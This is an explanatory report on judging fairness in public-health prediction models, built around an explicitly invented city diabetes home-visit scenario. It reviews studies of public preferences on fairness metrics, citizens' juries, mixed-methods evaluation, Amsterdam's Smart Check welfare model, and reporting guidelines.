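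Participants chose six attributes on average, and together they chose 19 of the 20 available. The most common choices were gender and foreign-worker status, with 21 people each, and age, with 20. Fifteen people chose telephone registration, which experts working with these data usually ignore. Some considered it irrelevant to a loan and worried that using it in the model would put people at a disadvantage. In the city, a similar attribute might be a missing email address or an old unpaid clinic bill.

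Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different attributes. Of the 128 pairings, 31 used counterfactual fairness and 28 used a definition the participant had made up. Most of these made-up definitions combined existing metrics. For example, some people wanted both equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness, so that qualified customers in every group would have the same chance and no individual's result would depend on an irrelevant attribute.

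Counterfactual fairness and equal detection would conflict in the city. Suppose the model ignores the district, so two people with the same record get the same score wherever they live. Counterfactual fairness then requires the same cut-off in both districts, which leads to the most cases plan and a 16-point gap in detection. Equal detection requires a lower cut-off in A, so the woman in B with a 45% risk goes without a visit she would get if she lived in A. Participants in the credit study never saw such a conflict in their own definitions, because the tool could not calculate those definitions. An evaluator who hears that residents want both notions should show them this case and ask which they would give up.

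For the attributes and metrics that participants most often paired, the average tolerance was between 3% and 6%, stricter than the 10% or 20% that experts commonly accept. Participants may have been this strict partly because they saw how one model performed but not what a bank would have to change to meet their limits. A limit of three percentage points would also be hard to verify. With detection rates of about 60%, an evaluator would need about 2,050 cases per group to estimate the gap to within three points, and district A has only 1,000.

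Luo and colleagues recruited a small, unusual sample of 30 people, of whom 29 had a degree and 27 were under about 40. Nine said the metrics took considerable time and effort to understand. Ten changed their ranking of the attributes by the end of the session, which suggests that a quick survey would have recorded some opinions that people were about to revise.

### Survey experiments on accuracy and equal impact

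In a conjoint experiment, respondents repeatedly choose between options whose features vary at random, and researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 1,975 American adults. Each person made 12 choices, four each about lending, insurance and health care.

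Participants always chose between two algorithms. The "equal treatment" algorithm leaves out attributes such as race and gender and is more accurate, but it makes more mistakes about one group. The "equal impact" algorithm reduces this difference but is somewhat less accurate. The researchers varied seven features, including the loss of accuracy, the disadvantaged group and the size of its disadvantage.

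Respondents chose the equal impact algorithm in 51.9% of the health care cases, 53.9% of the insurance cases and 54.8% of the lending cases. Support for this algorithm depended mainly on the size of the trade-off. Across all three domains, support fell from 65% when the algorithm was 5 percentage points less accurate to 39% when it was 20 points less accurate. Support rose from 47% to 61% as the disadvantage under equal treatment grew from 5% to 20%.

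An almost even split overall can hide large differences between groups. Modelled support for equal impact was 66% among Democrats, 54% among independents and 33% among Republicans. It was also higher among women than men, and among Black respondents than white ones. A health department that reported only the average would make the public seem lukewarm, when many people had a clear preference one way or the other.

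Mourali and colleagues doubted that respondents had fully understood the numbers. Saying that women are "20% more likely to be misclassified" does not specify which mistakes the algorithm makes or how many women they affect. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, on loans only, that described the errors as counts of people. In one version, the equal treatment algorithm wrongly refused 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women, while the equal impact algorithm wrongly refused 15 of every 100 in both groups. Participants had to pass a comprehension check, and 594 completed the study.

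| Loss of accuracy | Support for equal impact, first experiment | Support for equal impact, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Not tested | 83% |
| 5 points | 65% | 68% |
| 10 points | 56% | 38% |
| 15 points | Not tested | 15% |
| 20 points | 39% | Left out because of a misprint |

Support fell much faster in the follow-up. Clearer numbers may be the reason, but the follow-up also had different participants, who were told that a more accurate algorithm would earn the bank more money. The party divide remained, with modelled support of 66% among Democrats and 34% among Republicans.

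The follow-up also differs from a health programme in who is harmed by the lost accuracy. If there are equally many qualified men and women, both algorithms in the example above wrongly refuse the same number of people in total. The equal impact algorithm's extra mistakes must therefore be loans to people who will not repay, which lose the bank money. In the city, the harms of equal detection include leaving 45 people's diabetes undetected. Someone who is happy for a bank to lose money for the sake of equality might not accept sick people going undiagnosed for it.

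Participants in another large experiment cared much less about equality. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, had about 9,000 Americans compare judges, bank managers and algorithms that decide on bail or loans. Respondents saw the share of white people and the share of minority people whom each decision-maker wrongly jailed or refused, but had to work out the gap themselves. In the bail scenario, closing a 20-point gap between the groups mattered to respondents only as much as cutting the share wrongly jailed in both groups by three points.

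When Bansak and Paulson asked respondents to name their top priority in the bail scenario, 26% chose fairness and 20% chose avoiding wrongful detention. But their choices between decision-makers implied that avoiding wrongful detention mattered more to them. They may have felt they ought to say fairness, or have supported it in principle but given it up when it conflicted with other goals. Still, they gave more weight to wrongful detention of minority defendants than of white ones. This is closer to prioritizing a worse-off group than to wanting equal rates, so a low score for "fairness" doesn't mean people were indifferent to race.

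Respondents' rankings of the performance measures also differed less by political party than responses did in Mourali and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is the wording, since "equal impact" and "equal treatment" resemble political slogans and a table of error rates does not.

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues asked 3,000 American adults to choose between visits in which AI would diagnose a rash. Respondents were about 32 percentage points more likely to choose AI that outperformed a specialist than AI that did worse than a general practitioner. Compared with AI whose training data were not described, they were 12 points more likely to choose AI trained on data that represent the US population, but neither more nor less likely to choose AI trained mostly on white, male and wealthy patients.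 The experiment only asked what people would want for themselves, and a person who wants the most accurate test for their own rash can still want the city to spread its nurses evenly.

### Citizens' juries on health AI

A citizens' jury is a small group, chosen to resemble the wider population, that hears evidence over several days or weeks, discusses it and makes recommendations. Juries in the UK, Australia and Ireland have considered AI in health care.

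The two British juries met in Manchester and Coventry in 2019, with 18 people each. As van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, jurors had to choose between an accurate system that gives no explanation and less accurate ones that explain more. Of the 36 jurors, 31 chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes and 33 chose it for matching kidneys to patients, but only nine chose it for recruitment and eight for criminal justice.

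In explaining their reasons, one juror called the most accurate kidney system the fairest because it considered only whether the organ was suitable. Another warned that the data would favour people who were already well, because only patients healthy enough to get a transplant appear in the records. This is a good objection to the label, but the jurors did not vote on it.

Australia's jury considered the broader question of when health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) describes an 18-day process in 2023, mostly online, with 30 jurors. The jury made 15 recommendations, each supported by at least 24 members. These included a national charter for health AI, universal access to the technology, and training data that represent Australia's diversity.

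One juror opposed making diverse datasets mandatory, because a specialised dataset might serve a minority group better. Carter and colleagues note that both sides wanted health equity but disagreed about how to achieve it. An evaluator could test the juror's argument by comparing a model trained on everyone with one trained for the minority group, and counting how many cases each finds in that group.

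IPPOSI, an Irish platform of patient organisations, scientists and industry, convened 24 jurors between September and December 2024. *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) reports that a recommendation passed if at least 80% of jurors could "love", "like" or "live with" it. The 25 that passed included calls for a statutory regulator, equitable access and human oversight. The jurors also wanted AI to work alongside people, according to *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (The Irish Times, 2025). *Regulation for AI in healthcare required sooner rather than later* (Medical Independent, 2025) describes their support for the early use of low-risk, supervised tools to ease pressure on the health service.

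None of these juries chose between fairness notions. Universal or equitable access concerns who can benefit from AI, but does not determine how a system should distribute its mistakes. The city's model gives every resident a score under all three plans, so a right of access would not help to choose between them.

The same format could work for that choice. The British jurors compared three systems with stated levels of accuracy, and they could as easily have compared three ways of dividing home visits. The Irish voting scale might also suit such a question. In the invented vote above, fewer than half the residents rank any one plan first, but everyone ranks equal detection first or second, so perhaps 80% could live with it.

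### What each method yields, costs and hides

| | Survey experiment | Workshop | Citizens' jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it yields | How strongly many people react to each part of a trade-off | Reasons, overlooked attributes and new definitions | Recommendations from people who have heard evidence and each other |
| Time per participant | About 16 minutes in Mourali and colleagues' first experiment | About two hours in both credit studies | Five days in the UK, 18 days in Australia, 12 weeks in Ireland |
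| Known payments | Not reported | £15 to £20 per person | £525 per person in the UK, A$1,015 in Australia |
| What it can hide | Misunderstandings, reasons and options that nobody offered | How common a view is, and what quieter members think | Minority views that fail the vote, and the influence of organisers and witnesses |

The British payments come to £18,900, before the cost of staff, experts and rooms. Research Ireland's *Creating a 'learning' health system* lists a public grant of €59,976 for the Irish jury. Few local health departments could spend that much on each system they evaluate.

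Juries also include fewer missed people than their demographic balance suggests. The Australian organisers posted 6,000 invitations and got 109 eligible replies, a response rate of 1.8%. They lent out computers and paid for travel, but excluded people who could not take part in a group discussion in English. In the city, the same rule could exclude some of the people who avoid the clinic because nobody there speaks their language.

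Witnesses can also influence a jury. The British jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor, whereas the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems. This may partly explain why jurors cared so much about accuracy in health care. In Australia, the four experts who briefed the jury also co-wrote the study, although they reviewed each other's presentations. The British organisers went further by having an independent panel check the materials for bias and separate teams run the juries and analyse the discussions.

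Workshops would be a sensible first step for the diabetes programme, because residents may propose a plan the city has not considered. A survey can then measure support for the plans that remain. A jury is worth its cost if the decision affects many people for years and they disagree strongly in the survey.

### From bank loans to home visits

Few studies ask people directly which fairness notion a health system should follow. Luo and colleagues' review of earlier work on people's preferred metrics cites two studies that cover health care and four that cover loans. Mourali and colleagues' first experiment put the same trade-off to the same people in three domains, including health care. Support for equal impact was only about three points lower in health care than in lending, and respondents reacted in much the same way to a loss of accuracy or a larger disadvantage. Residents, too, will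 probably accept a small loss for the sake of equality and reject a large one.

The exact percentages don't apply well to the city's choice, because the smallest loss that Mourali and colleagues tested was two percentage points, and the city would lose less than half a point with equal detection. Scarcity is the reason for the dispute in the diabetes programme, but their respondents reacted the same way whether a service was scarce or plentiful. That may be a real preference, or people may have overlooked scarcity because it was one line in a seven-line table.

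The metrics people preferred are even less likely to carry over to the city. Participants in the credit studies liked to compare customers with similar jobs and savings, and a bank has good reason to consider both. The closest equivalent in the city is a medical record, which contains little about anyone who avoids doctors. Everyone in the credit data had a recorded rating, so participants never had to think about people like the 400 in B without a recorded diagnosis.

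Child protection may be a closer comparison to the diabetes programme than lending is, because in both a public agency acts on predictions about people who have not applied for anything. Luo and colleagues cite a study of systems that predict child maltreatment, in which some participants preferred equalised odds and others preferred statistical parity, whereas nobody in the EARN study put statistical parity first. But these preferences may not fit the diabetes programme either, because its home visits are an offer of help, while being flagged for maltreatment is a burden.

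The city therefore has to ask its own residents. If it showed the card to a random sample of 200 people in each district, it could estimate each district's support for a plan to within about seven percentage points. A difference of ten points or more between the districts would be hard to attribute to chance. The city would still need to invite people without a doctor separately.

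## Reaching a judgement from both kinds of evidence

The city now has detection rates, an argument about justice, interview transcripts and residents' opinions of the three plans. It still has to choose a plan or decide against the programme, and some of the evidence will conflict. Health researchers have long combined qualitative and quantitative work in a single study, called a mixed-methods design, and they have practical advice on ordering the work and handling results that disagree. People who study how health systems decide what to pay for have the most useful answers to the separate question of whose preferences should count.

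### Which work to do first

Fetters, Curry and Creswell (2013), in *Achieving Integration in Mixed Methods Designs*, distinguish three basic designs by the order of the work.

An evaluator who doubts the label, or doesn't know which groups to compare, should start with fieldwork and use it to decide what to measure. This order is called an exploratory sequential design. Fetters and colleagues describe a team that adapted a patient survey for the Arabian Gulf. In interviews, people brought up gender relations, diet and interpreters, none of which the survey covered. The team used participants' phrases to word the new questions.

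When a study bases its survey on interviews, interviewing only a few people can limit the rest of the study. *From Awareness to Action* (2026) describes a study of how researchers at Dutch institutions deal with fairness when they use machine learning in public health. The team invited 33 experts to an interview and based its survey questions on what the four who took part said. The team wasn't aiming for saturation, but the survey could easily have missed concerns that none of the four raised.

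If the metrics show a clear gap and nobody knows the cause, the interviews should come second, in an explanatory sequential design. In *Investigation of Barriers and Facilitators to Medication Adherence*, researchers surveyed type 2 diabetes patients first, then interviewed some of them to find out why four groups had answered differently. In district B, the evaluator would also have to recruit people who are missing from the data.

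In a convergent design, the evaluator does the qualitative and quantitative work at about the same time and compares the results afterwards. This suits an agency that has little time or wants neither set of results to influence the other. However, the evaluator may learn from the interviews too late that the metrics used the wrong outcome.

Larger studies use several of these designs in sequence. Fetters and colleagues describe a study of deaths after heart attacks. Researchers used national data to pick 11 American hospitals with very high or very low death rates, then interviewed 158 of their staff. They used ideas from the interviews to design a survey of 537 hospitals. Hospitals that encouraged clinicians to solve problems creatively had death rates 0.84 percentage points lower than those that did not.

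The diabetes programme also needs a chain of methods. Because the label is in doubt, the city starts with the interviews in B, then checks the records, calculates the metrics and finally asks residents about the three plans. If it had used only the metrics, it would have seen a detection rate of 65% in B and 60% in A, and might have moved visits out of B to close the gap.

### Putting the findings side by side

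A joint display is a table or figure that puts related qualitative and quantitative results side by side. *Web-Based Nursing Intervention to Promote Physical Activity Among Older Adults*, a trial protocol, describes four steps for building one. The researchers list the findings of one kind, match them with related findings of the other kind, check the matches, and write down what each pair implies. An evaluator judging fairness needs one more column, for the moral reason each finding matters.

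All the findings and quotations in this display for the city are invented.

| Number | Testimony | Moral reason | What they imply together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses test 500 people in B whom the model did not flag and find 49 with diabetes. The records predicted 34. | "They asked for a rent contract, and I don't have one." | A clinic's paperwork should not cost people their claim to help. | People in B avoid clinics or get turned away, so their cases go unrecorded. The measured detection rate of 65% is too high. |
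| Within a year, family doctors diagnose half of the people the nurses miss in A, but only a quarter in B. | "If she hadn't knocked, I'd never have known." | Missing someone is worse where nobody else is likely to find them. | Equal detection by nurses would still leave B behind. |
| Of 200 people surveyed in A, 62% accept the most-cases plan if nurses still find at least half of the people with diabetes there. Without that guarantee, 35% accept it. | "I've got a doctor, so send them over there. Just don't forget us." | Everyone with diabetes should have a reasonable chance of a diagnosis. | A should have a minimum detection rate of 50%. |
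| In a trial run, 8% of the people visited felt ashamed. | "Everyone on the stairs knew why the van had come." | Stigma also harms people who gain nothing from the visit. | Nurses should come in ordinary cars. |

Fetters and colleagues name three ways the two kinds of findings can relate. They can confirm each other, as in the top row, where the blood tests and the interviews both indicate missing cases. The tests are strong evidence by themselves, since the 6.8% predicted from the records falls below their 95% confidence interval of about 7.5% to 12.7%. Findings can also expand each other, as in the third row, where the survey shows how many people in A would accept fewer visits and the quotation suggests why. Finally, they can contradict each other, which Fetters and colleagues call discordance.

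*Applying mixed methods to pilot feasibility studies to inform intervention trials* warns researchers against using a joint display only to check for agreement. For example, in *The Impact of a Personal Cancer Diagnosis on the Psychological Health*, a study of young people with cancer, anxiety and depression scores did not differ significantly by sex, age at diagnosis or phase of treatment. But in interviews, female participants more often described distracting themselves through music or art therapy, while male participants more often described avoidance. These findings don't contradict each other, but a hospital that looked only at the scores might offer everyone the same help.

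### When numbers and testimony conflict

In *Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research*, Moffatt, White and colleagues (2006) got conflicting results when they tested whether advice on welfare benefits improved the health of people aged 60 and over in Newcastle. In a trial with 126 participants, questionnaires on health and social life showed almost no effect. But in interviews with 25 of them, people who had gained money described better food, transport, paid help at home and peace of mind.

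The researchers examined the conflict in six ways, which an evaluator can turn into questions:

1. Were the two methods answering the same question?
2. Was each piece of work sound by its own standards?
3. Did they cover similar people?
4. Would more data settle the matter?
5. Did the programme run as planned?
6. Did the measured outcomes match the ones that people described?

Several facts helped explain the conflict. The trial was a small pilot that could detect only large effects. Of the people entitled to money, 14% had not received any by the first follow-up after their assessment. The questionnaires also left out some outcomes that people valued, such as staying independent. Moffatt and colleagues put the conflict down largely to this mismatch.

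All the interviewees viewed the advice positively, even those who got nothing from it, so their views may partly reflect gratitude for a kind visitor. *The clinical and cost effectiveness of a Breathlessness Intervention Service*, a later trial of a service for breathless patients, also got a more positive result from its interviews than from its measurements.

For fairness, the two directions of conflict need different treatment.

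**The metrics pass, but people report harm.** A good score does not disprove the report, so the evaluator should check the records, the label and the choice of groups before doubting the people. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* describes a model of long-term opioid use after surgery that seemed to work much better for Black patients than for white patients. Black patients were less than 5% of the sample. When the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics, the difference shrank, and the same happened with another model. They suspect that unequal access to care and poor data made the model look better for Black patients than it was.

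Missing data can also bias a metric in the opposite direction. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* cites a study of asthma predictions in which 41% of the poorest children lacked relevant records, compared with 24% of better-off children. This partly explains why the error rate was about a third higher for the poorest children. An evaluator therefore can't infer the direction of the error just from knowing that records are incomplete.

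If the data prove reliable, the harm may be one that error rates don't measure, such as the shame in the last row of the display, and the evaluator has to judge it separately. Sometimes the cause is something other than the model, such as a rude receptionist, which is still worth fixing but can't be fixed by retraining the model.

**People are content, but the gap is large.** The gap remains a reason to act until someone gives a good explanation for it. People who say they are content may not know about the gap, or they may be the ones the system serves well. They may also have learned to expect little. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people adjust them to what they think they can get. For example, a man in B who has never had a doctor might call one visit in ten years adequate.

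People may have good reasons for modest wishes, and it would be arrogant to attribute them all to low expectations. None of Moffatt and colleagues' interviewees thought that extra money would improve their existing illnesses, which they put down to age, family history or fate. This could be resignation or a sensible view of arthritis at 80. An evaluator can test this by giving people the missing information and asking again. For example, the evaluator could show the man in B how often people in A see a doctor and what early treatment of diabetes prevents. If he still wants no visit, the nurse should not visit him. But his answer does not justify a gap that affects other people, who may want the visit.

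### How much weight preferences carry

A residents' vote could overlook people with undiagnosed diabetes, who are only 3,000 of the 20,000 residents and mostly don't know they have it. If low turnout in B meant that more people voted in A, the equal-visits plan could win, and nurses would miss 950 people in B. The argument for letting residents decide is that it's their health and their money.

Jansen, Baltussen and Bærøe (2018) argue in *Stakeholder Participation for Legitimate Priority Setting* that a health authority has the moral right to set priorities only if it treats everyone as an equal, which means giving people good reasons to accept the process as fair even when they wanted another result. They build on "accountability for reasonableness", a framework that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for deciding which treatments a health system will cover.

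Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, applies the framework to the choice of fairness metric. The two problems are alike because people reasonably disagree, no option satisfies every claim, and somebody has to decide anyway. Adapted to algorithms, the framework has four conditions:

- **Publicity:** the decision and the reasons for it are public. Wong adds that the agency must explain in plain language who stands to gain and who stands to lose.
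- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant.
- **Revision and appeal:** people can challenge the decision, and the agency can change it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- **Regulation:** a public body makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

Under this framework, the reason behind a preference matters more than the number of people who share it. One person saying "I can't leave my flat to get tested" counts for more than many people saying "I want more visits in my district". This protects minorities, but it also gives power to whoever sorts the reasons. Critics point out that the framework never properly defines "fair-minded", so an official could dismiss an awkward objection as irrelevant.

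Wong therefore considers a stricter condition from the philosopher Badano. It requires decision-makers to look for the choice that is most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable, and does not let them override a vulnerable person's claim by appealing to overall efficiency.

In the city, the result of this test depends on which chance people are supposed to find acceptable. If it is the chance that a nurse finds their diabetes, the lowest figure is 60% under the equal-detection plan and 51% under the most-cases plan, so the test favours equal detection. If it is the chance that anyone diagnoses it within a year, the lowest figures are 70% and 75%, so the test favours the most-cases plan. The finding about family doctors therefore matters more here than the philosophy. Wong accepts that the condition does not itself settle competing claims.

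Jansen and colleagues argue that an authority is especially accountable to people who lose by its decision. These include people whose health suffers directly, people who lose their treatment to a newly approved service, staff who have to give patients the bad news, and staff who must carry out a decision they strongly disagree with. Under the most-cases plan, this group would include the people in A who miss out on a visit and the nurse who has to explain this to them.

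Their checklist of 29 questions covers, for instance, whether organisers have tried to include people who are hard to reach, whether participants know how the authority will use their views, and whether an appeal can lead to a revision. The checklist is based on ethical reasoning and earlier literature, so studies have yet to show that authorities who use it make fairer decisions.

Discussion won't always produce agreement. In *Variations in stakeholders' priorities and views on randomisation and funding decisions*, von Vopelius‐Feldt, Brandling and Benger (2018) spoke to 32 people about specialist emergency teams for cardiac arrest in the UK. Patients and members of the public, charities, funders, researchers and providers all valued fairness, doing good and scientific enquiry. Yet the patient group thought it unethical to assign the teams at random in a trial, while the funders worried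 mainly about what the teams cost. Von Vopelius‐Feldt and colleagues traced these views largely to each group's situation, which more discussion would not change. But they met each group separately, so they could not see whether a joint discussion would have changed anyone's mind.

*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) uses a formula to reach a decision. Each stakeholder scores the possible actions and outcomes from 0 to 1, and a "compromise function" combines the scores. Suppose that A's residents score the equal-visits, equal-detection and most-cases plans at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and B's residents score them at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. If the function adds the scores, equal detection wins with 1.4. But if B's residents exaggerate with scores of 0, 0.3 and 1, the most-cases plan wins, also with 1.4. Vineis and colleagues assume that people report their real preferences, which is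 a lot to assume in a dispute over scarce visits, and they leave strategic answers to later work.

Jansen and colleagues leave the final decision to an acceptable voting procedure or to legitimately appointed decision-makers. The council can therefore decide even if disagreement persists, and it can publish the objections and answer them.

**Principles and preferences diverge.** The evaluator should ask people for their reasons, and what to do next depends on the answer:

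- If the reason reveals a claim that the principle overlooked, revise the principle. Someone in A who can't leave home is in much the same position as someone in B without a doctor.
- If the principles allow several options, follow the preference. Residents are entitled to decide how much total benefit they would give up for equality.
- If the preference would deny other people's claims for no reason they could accept, do not follow it. A majority might want nurses to skip residents without immigration papers, but those residents can be just as ill.

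An evaluator who applies the last rule too readily will overrule everyone who disagrees. One safeguard is to limit the evaluator to an advisory role and require them to give their reasons publicly, so that people on the losing side can contest those reasons.

### Consultation that changes nothing, and deciding not to deploy

Amsterdam's Smart Check is a well-documented case of a city that measured fairness and consulted affected people, although it is a welfare system rather than a health programme. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model scored applications for social assistance and selected some for officials to investigate. The city wanted wrongful investigations to fall evenly across groups.

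The city presented the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and the council considered it disproportionate to process everyone's personal data to find them. The developers removed age and other variables that worried the council and continued with the plan.

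In a test that May, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team changed how much weight past cases had in training, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared. In a 2023 live pilot with nearly 1,600 applications, bias returned, this time against Dutch nationals and women. The alderman in charge ended the project that November.

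Accounts of the pilot differ. Pulitzer Center reports that the model flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city reports on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The city also credits residents with a "crucial role" in development. Residents influenced which variables the model used but could not get the project stopped, which was what they had asked for.

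Reweighting could not have met the council's main objection, because it wasn't about error rates. An agency that consults people should tell them beforehand whether the whole project is open to question or only its details. It should also decide in advance what would make it stop the project. The Municipality of Amsterdam promised in the Dutch algorithm register to determine after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents, but that promise leaves open how much bias is too much.

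An agency should decide against deployment in any of these situations:

- No version of the system gives every group the minimum it is owed.
- The system could do serious harm that the agency cannot undo, and the evaluation has not ruled it out.
- The people who bear the burden have an objection that the agency cannot answer with reasons they could accept.
- A simpler measure would achieve as much.

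Deciding not to deploy a model also has drawbacks. Amsterdam returned to relying on its caseworkers, although the city had found in its own analysis that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. An evaluator should therefore compute the same metrics for the existing practice and ask the same people about it. Otherwise the agency may reject a flawed model in favour of a worse practice that nobody has evaluated.

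### The decision on the home visits

The city first has to decide whether to use the model at all, and it has good grounds to do so. If nurses visited 1,500 people at random in each district, they would find about 450 people with diabetes in total. If they made all 3,000 random visits in B, they would find about 600. With the model, they would find at least 1,725 under any of the plans. The visits are voluntary, and nobody in the invented interviews objects to the use of medical records for this purpose. The clinic should drop its rule about proof of address whether or not the city uses the model, because this would help people in B, but it would not reach people who feel well and have no reason to see a doctor.

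The choice between the plans depends heavily on what happens to the people the nurses miss. This table adds the diagnoses that family doctors make within a year.

| Plan | Found by nurses (A / B) | Diagnosed within a year (A / B) | Total diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal visits | 67.5% / 52.5% | 83.8% / 64.4% | 2,125 |
| Equal detection | 60% / 60% | 80% / 70% | 2,200 |
| Most cases | 51% / 66.8% | 75.5% / 75.1% | 2,256 |

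The equal-visits plan diagnoses the fewest people and leaves the widest gap after a year, so its only advantage is giving both districts the same number of visits. The equal-detection plan treats the districts alike on the day the nurses visit, but not a year later.

The city should choose the most-cases plan. It diagnoses the most people, gives people with diabetes in both districts about the same chance of a diagnosis within a year, and sends help to people who are unlikely to get it elsewhere. It also keeps the detection rate in A above the 50% that residents there asked for. The fieldwork showed that this plan is the more equal one as well as the one that finds 45 more cases. Without that evidence, it would have seemed less equal.

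Nurses will still miss 90 people in A whom they would have found under equal detection. Doctors will probably diagnose half of them within the year, but later than a nurse would have, and the other 45 will go without treatment. The city owes A an explanation that the people missed there could accept. It can explain that a person whom nurses miss in B is half as likely as one in A to get a diagnosis from a doctor, and that the same number of visits finds more illness in B.

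The 38% of respondents in A who rejected the plan even with the guarantee also deserve an answer. Suppose some say they are housebound. The city could open a phone line where anyone can ask for a review of their score, and give callers the visits that other households turn down. If another agency gained access to the address list, for instance to look for people without immigration papers, the city should stop the visits.

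The guarantee to A has little room for error. A detection rate of 51% among 1,000 cases is only ten people above the minimum, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 54%. If the rate proves too low, the city will have to move visits back to A, about 33 for every ten more people found there. If A's residents had insisted on 55% instead of 50%, equal detection would have been the only one of the three plans to meet the guarantee without leaving B further behind.

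The finding most likely to reverse the choice would be that family doctors in B diagnose half of the people the nurses miss, as they do in A. Equal detection would then be the better plan, because it would bring both districts to 80% within a year, while the most-cases plan would leave A at 75.5% and B at 83.4% and diagnose only about 22 more people in total. Dropping the address rule could raise the doctors' share of diagnoses in B to that level, so the city should drop it, check after a year whether more people in B are seeing a doctor, and be ready to give A back its 300 visits.

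## Reporting the evaluation and following it up

The city has promised a minimum detection rate for A and a review of the plan after a year. Residents can hold the city to these promises only if it publishes its evaluation, keeps measuring and names someone who must act on the results.

### What a report should contain

A good report lets readers check the conclusion and, if they disagree, say exactly where. A report on the diabetes programme could cover the following in a few pages.

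| Item | What the city would write |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which of 20,000 residents get one of 3,000 home visits |
| Fairness notion chosen, and why | The same chance of a diagnosis within a year in both districts, because people benefit from a diagnosis whoever makes it |
| Notions rejected, and why | Equal visits diagnoses the fewest people. Equal detection by nurses leaves B ten percentage points behind after a year |
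| Group sizes and uncertainty | Detection rate of 51% among 1,000 cases in A (95% confidence interval 48% to 54%) and 67% among 2,000 cases in B (65% to 69%) |
| Weak points in the data | 400 people with diabetes in B have no recorded diagnosis |
| People consulted | 200 survey respondents in A, and 20 residents of B who had not seen a doctor for three years |
| What they changed | A minimum detection rate for A, ordinary cars for the nurses, and an end to the clinic's rule about proof of address |
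| Who must act | The programme director, within a month of any figure crossing a published limit |

The report should give counts as well as rates, so that readers can calculate the metrics the city did not choose. For example, a reader who cares about unnecessary visits can use the numbers of residents, visits, cases and cases found in each district to work out that the false alarm rate is 4.3% in A and 9.6% in B. The report should also give confidence intervals next to the rates.

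Published counts can also reveal private information about individuals. If a table shows that one of the three Somali speakers in a street has diabetes, the neighbours may guess who it is. The city can merge small groups in the public version and show the full table to an independent reviewer. Pinto and colleagues recommend this kind of tiered access for sensitive data.

A list of meetings is poor evidence of consultation, because it would look the same if the city had ignored everyone who came. The report should include the requests the city refused and the city's answer to the people in A who rejected the plan.

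### What researchers do now

Few researchers in the field could fill in that table. The survey in *From Awareness to Action* asked 73 people who work with machine learning in public health at Dutch institutions about their practice in 2025.

| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Assess bias with sensitivity analysis | 67% |
| Assess bias by informal discussion | 52% |
| Assess bias with fairness metrics | 14% |
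| Assess bias by external review | 11% |
| Involve stakeholders to improve fairness | 44% |
| Define fairness minimally or not at all in their projects | 58% |
| Take minimal or no steps to reduce bias | 72% |
| Monitor fairness minimally or not at all | 81% |

Many of these researchers look for bias without having written down what would count as unfair. If they find a gap between groups, they have no agreed way to decide whether it matters. Lack of training may be a bigger obstacle than unwillingness. Although 84% would accept a small or moderate loss of accuracy for the sake of fairness, half said their organisation had no training programme on fairness, and nobody named internal training as a source of knowledge.

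Respondents also ranked several aims. Making sure that recommendations are not worse for any income group came first, with an average rank of 2.12, ahead of equal recommendations across groups, at 2.74. This ranking is weak evidence for either of two interpretations. Respondents may care more about protecting the worst-off group than about equality. Alternatively, because recommendations that are no worse for any income group could simply be equal ones, some respondents may have been choosing equality between income groups over equality between groups in general.

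The percentages from these 73 people can't be generalised to all Dutch researchers, because there was no complete list from which to draw a random sample. Respondents described their own work, which the survey team did not observe. People who answer a survey about fairness probably care about it more than most, so practice elsewhere could be worse. Only 16 respondents worked for government bodies, so the survey is a poor guide to what health agencies do.

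Published studies look even worse. *Machine Learning and Public Health* (Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab, 2025) reviewed 35 articles from 2021 to early 2025 that used Dutch data or had authors at Dutch institutions. Two reviewers scored each article on ten questions, from 0 for no information to 3 for extensive information. The average score was 1.64 for the description of sampling and missing data, but only 0.07 for sensitive attributes and 0.06 for fairness. Thirty-one of the articles did not mention fairness, and none used a fairness metric.

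Many of the studies had collected data on sex or other social characteristics, so their authors could have compared error rates between at least some groups. The scores are based on what authors reported, and some may have made comparisons they left out. The reviewers relied on Google Scholar's ranking of results and found all their articles among the first 100 abstracts of each search, so they may have missed relevant work. Only two of the models were in use. A health department that wanted to adopt one of the others would have to do the whole fairness evaluation itself.

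### What the guidelines ask for

Reporting guidelines differ in how fully they cover numbers, reasons and consultation. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, has items on all three. Researchers should report performance with confidence intervals for important subgroups, explain any approach they took to fairness, and describe how patients and the public were involved or state that they were not. Altamirano and colleagues object that its advice on subgroups is too general and doesn't specify fairness metrics. A checklist for so many kinds of model can hardly prescribe one metric, but researchers who follow it can still choose one that makes their model look fairer, so their reasons for the choice deserve the closest reading.

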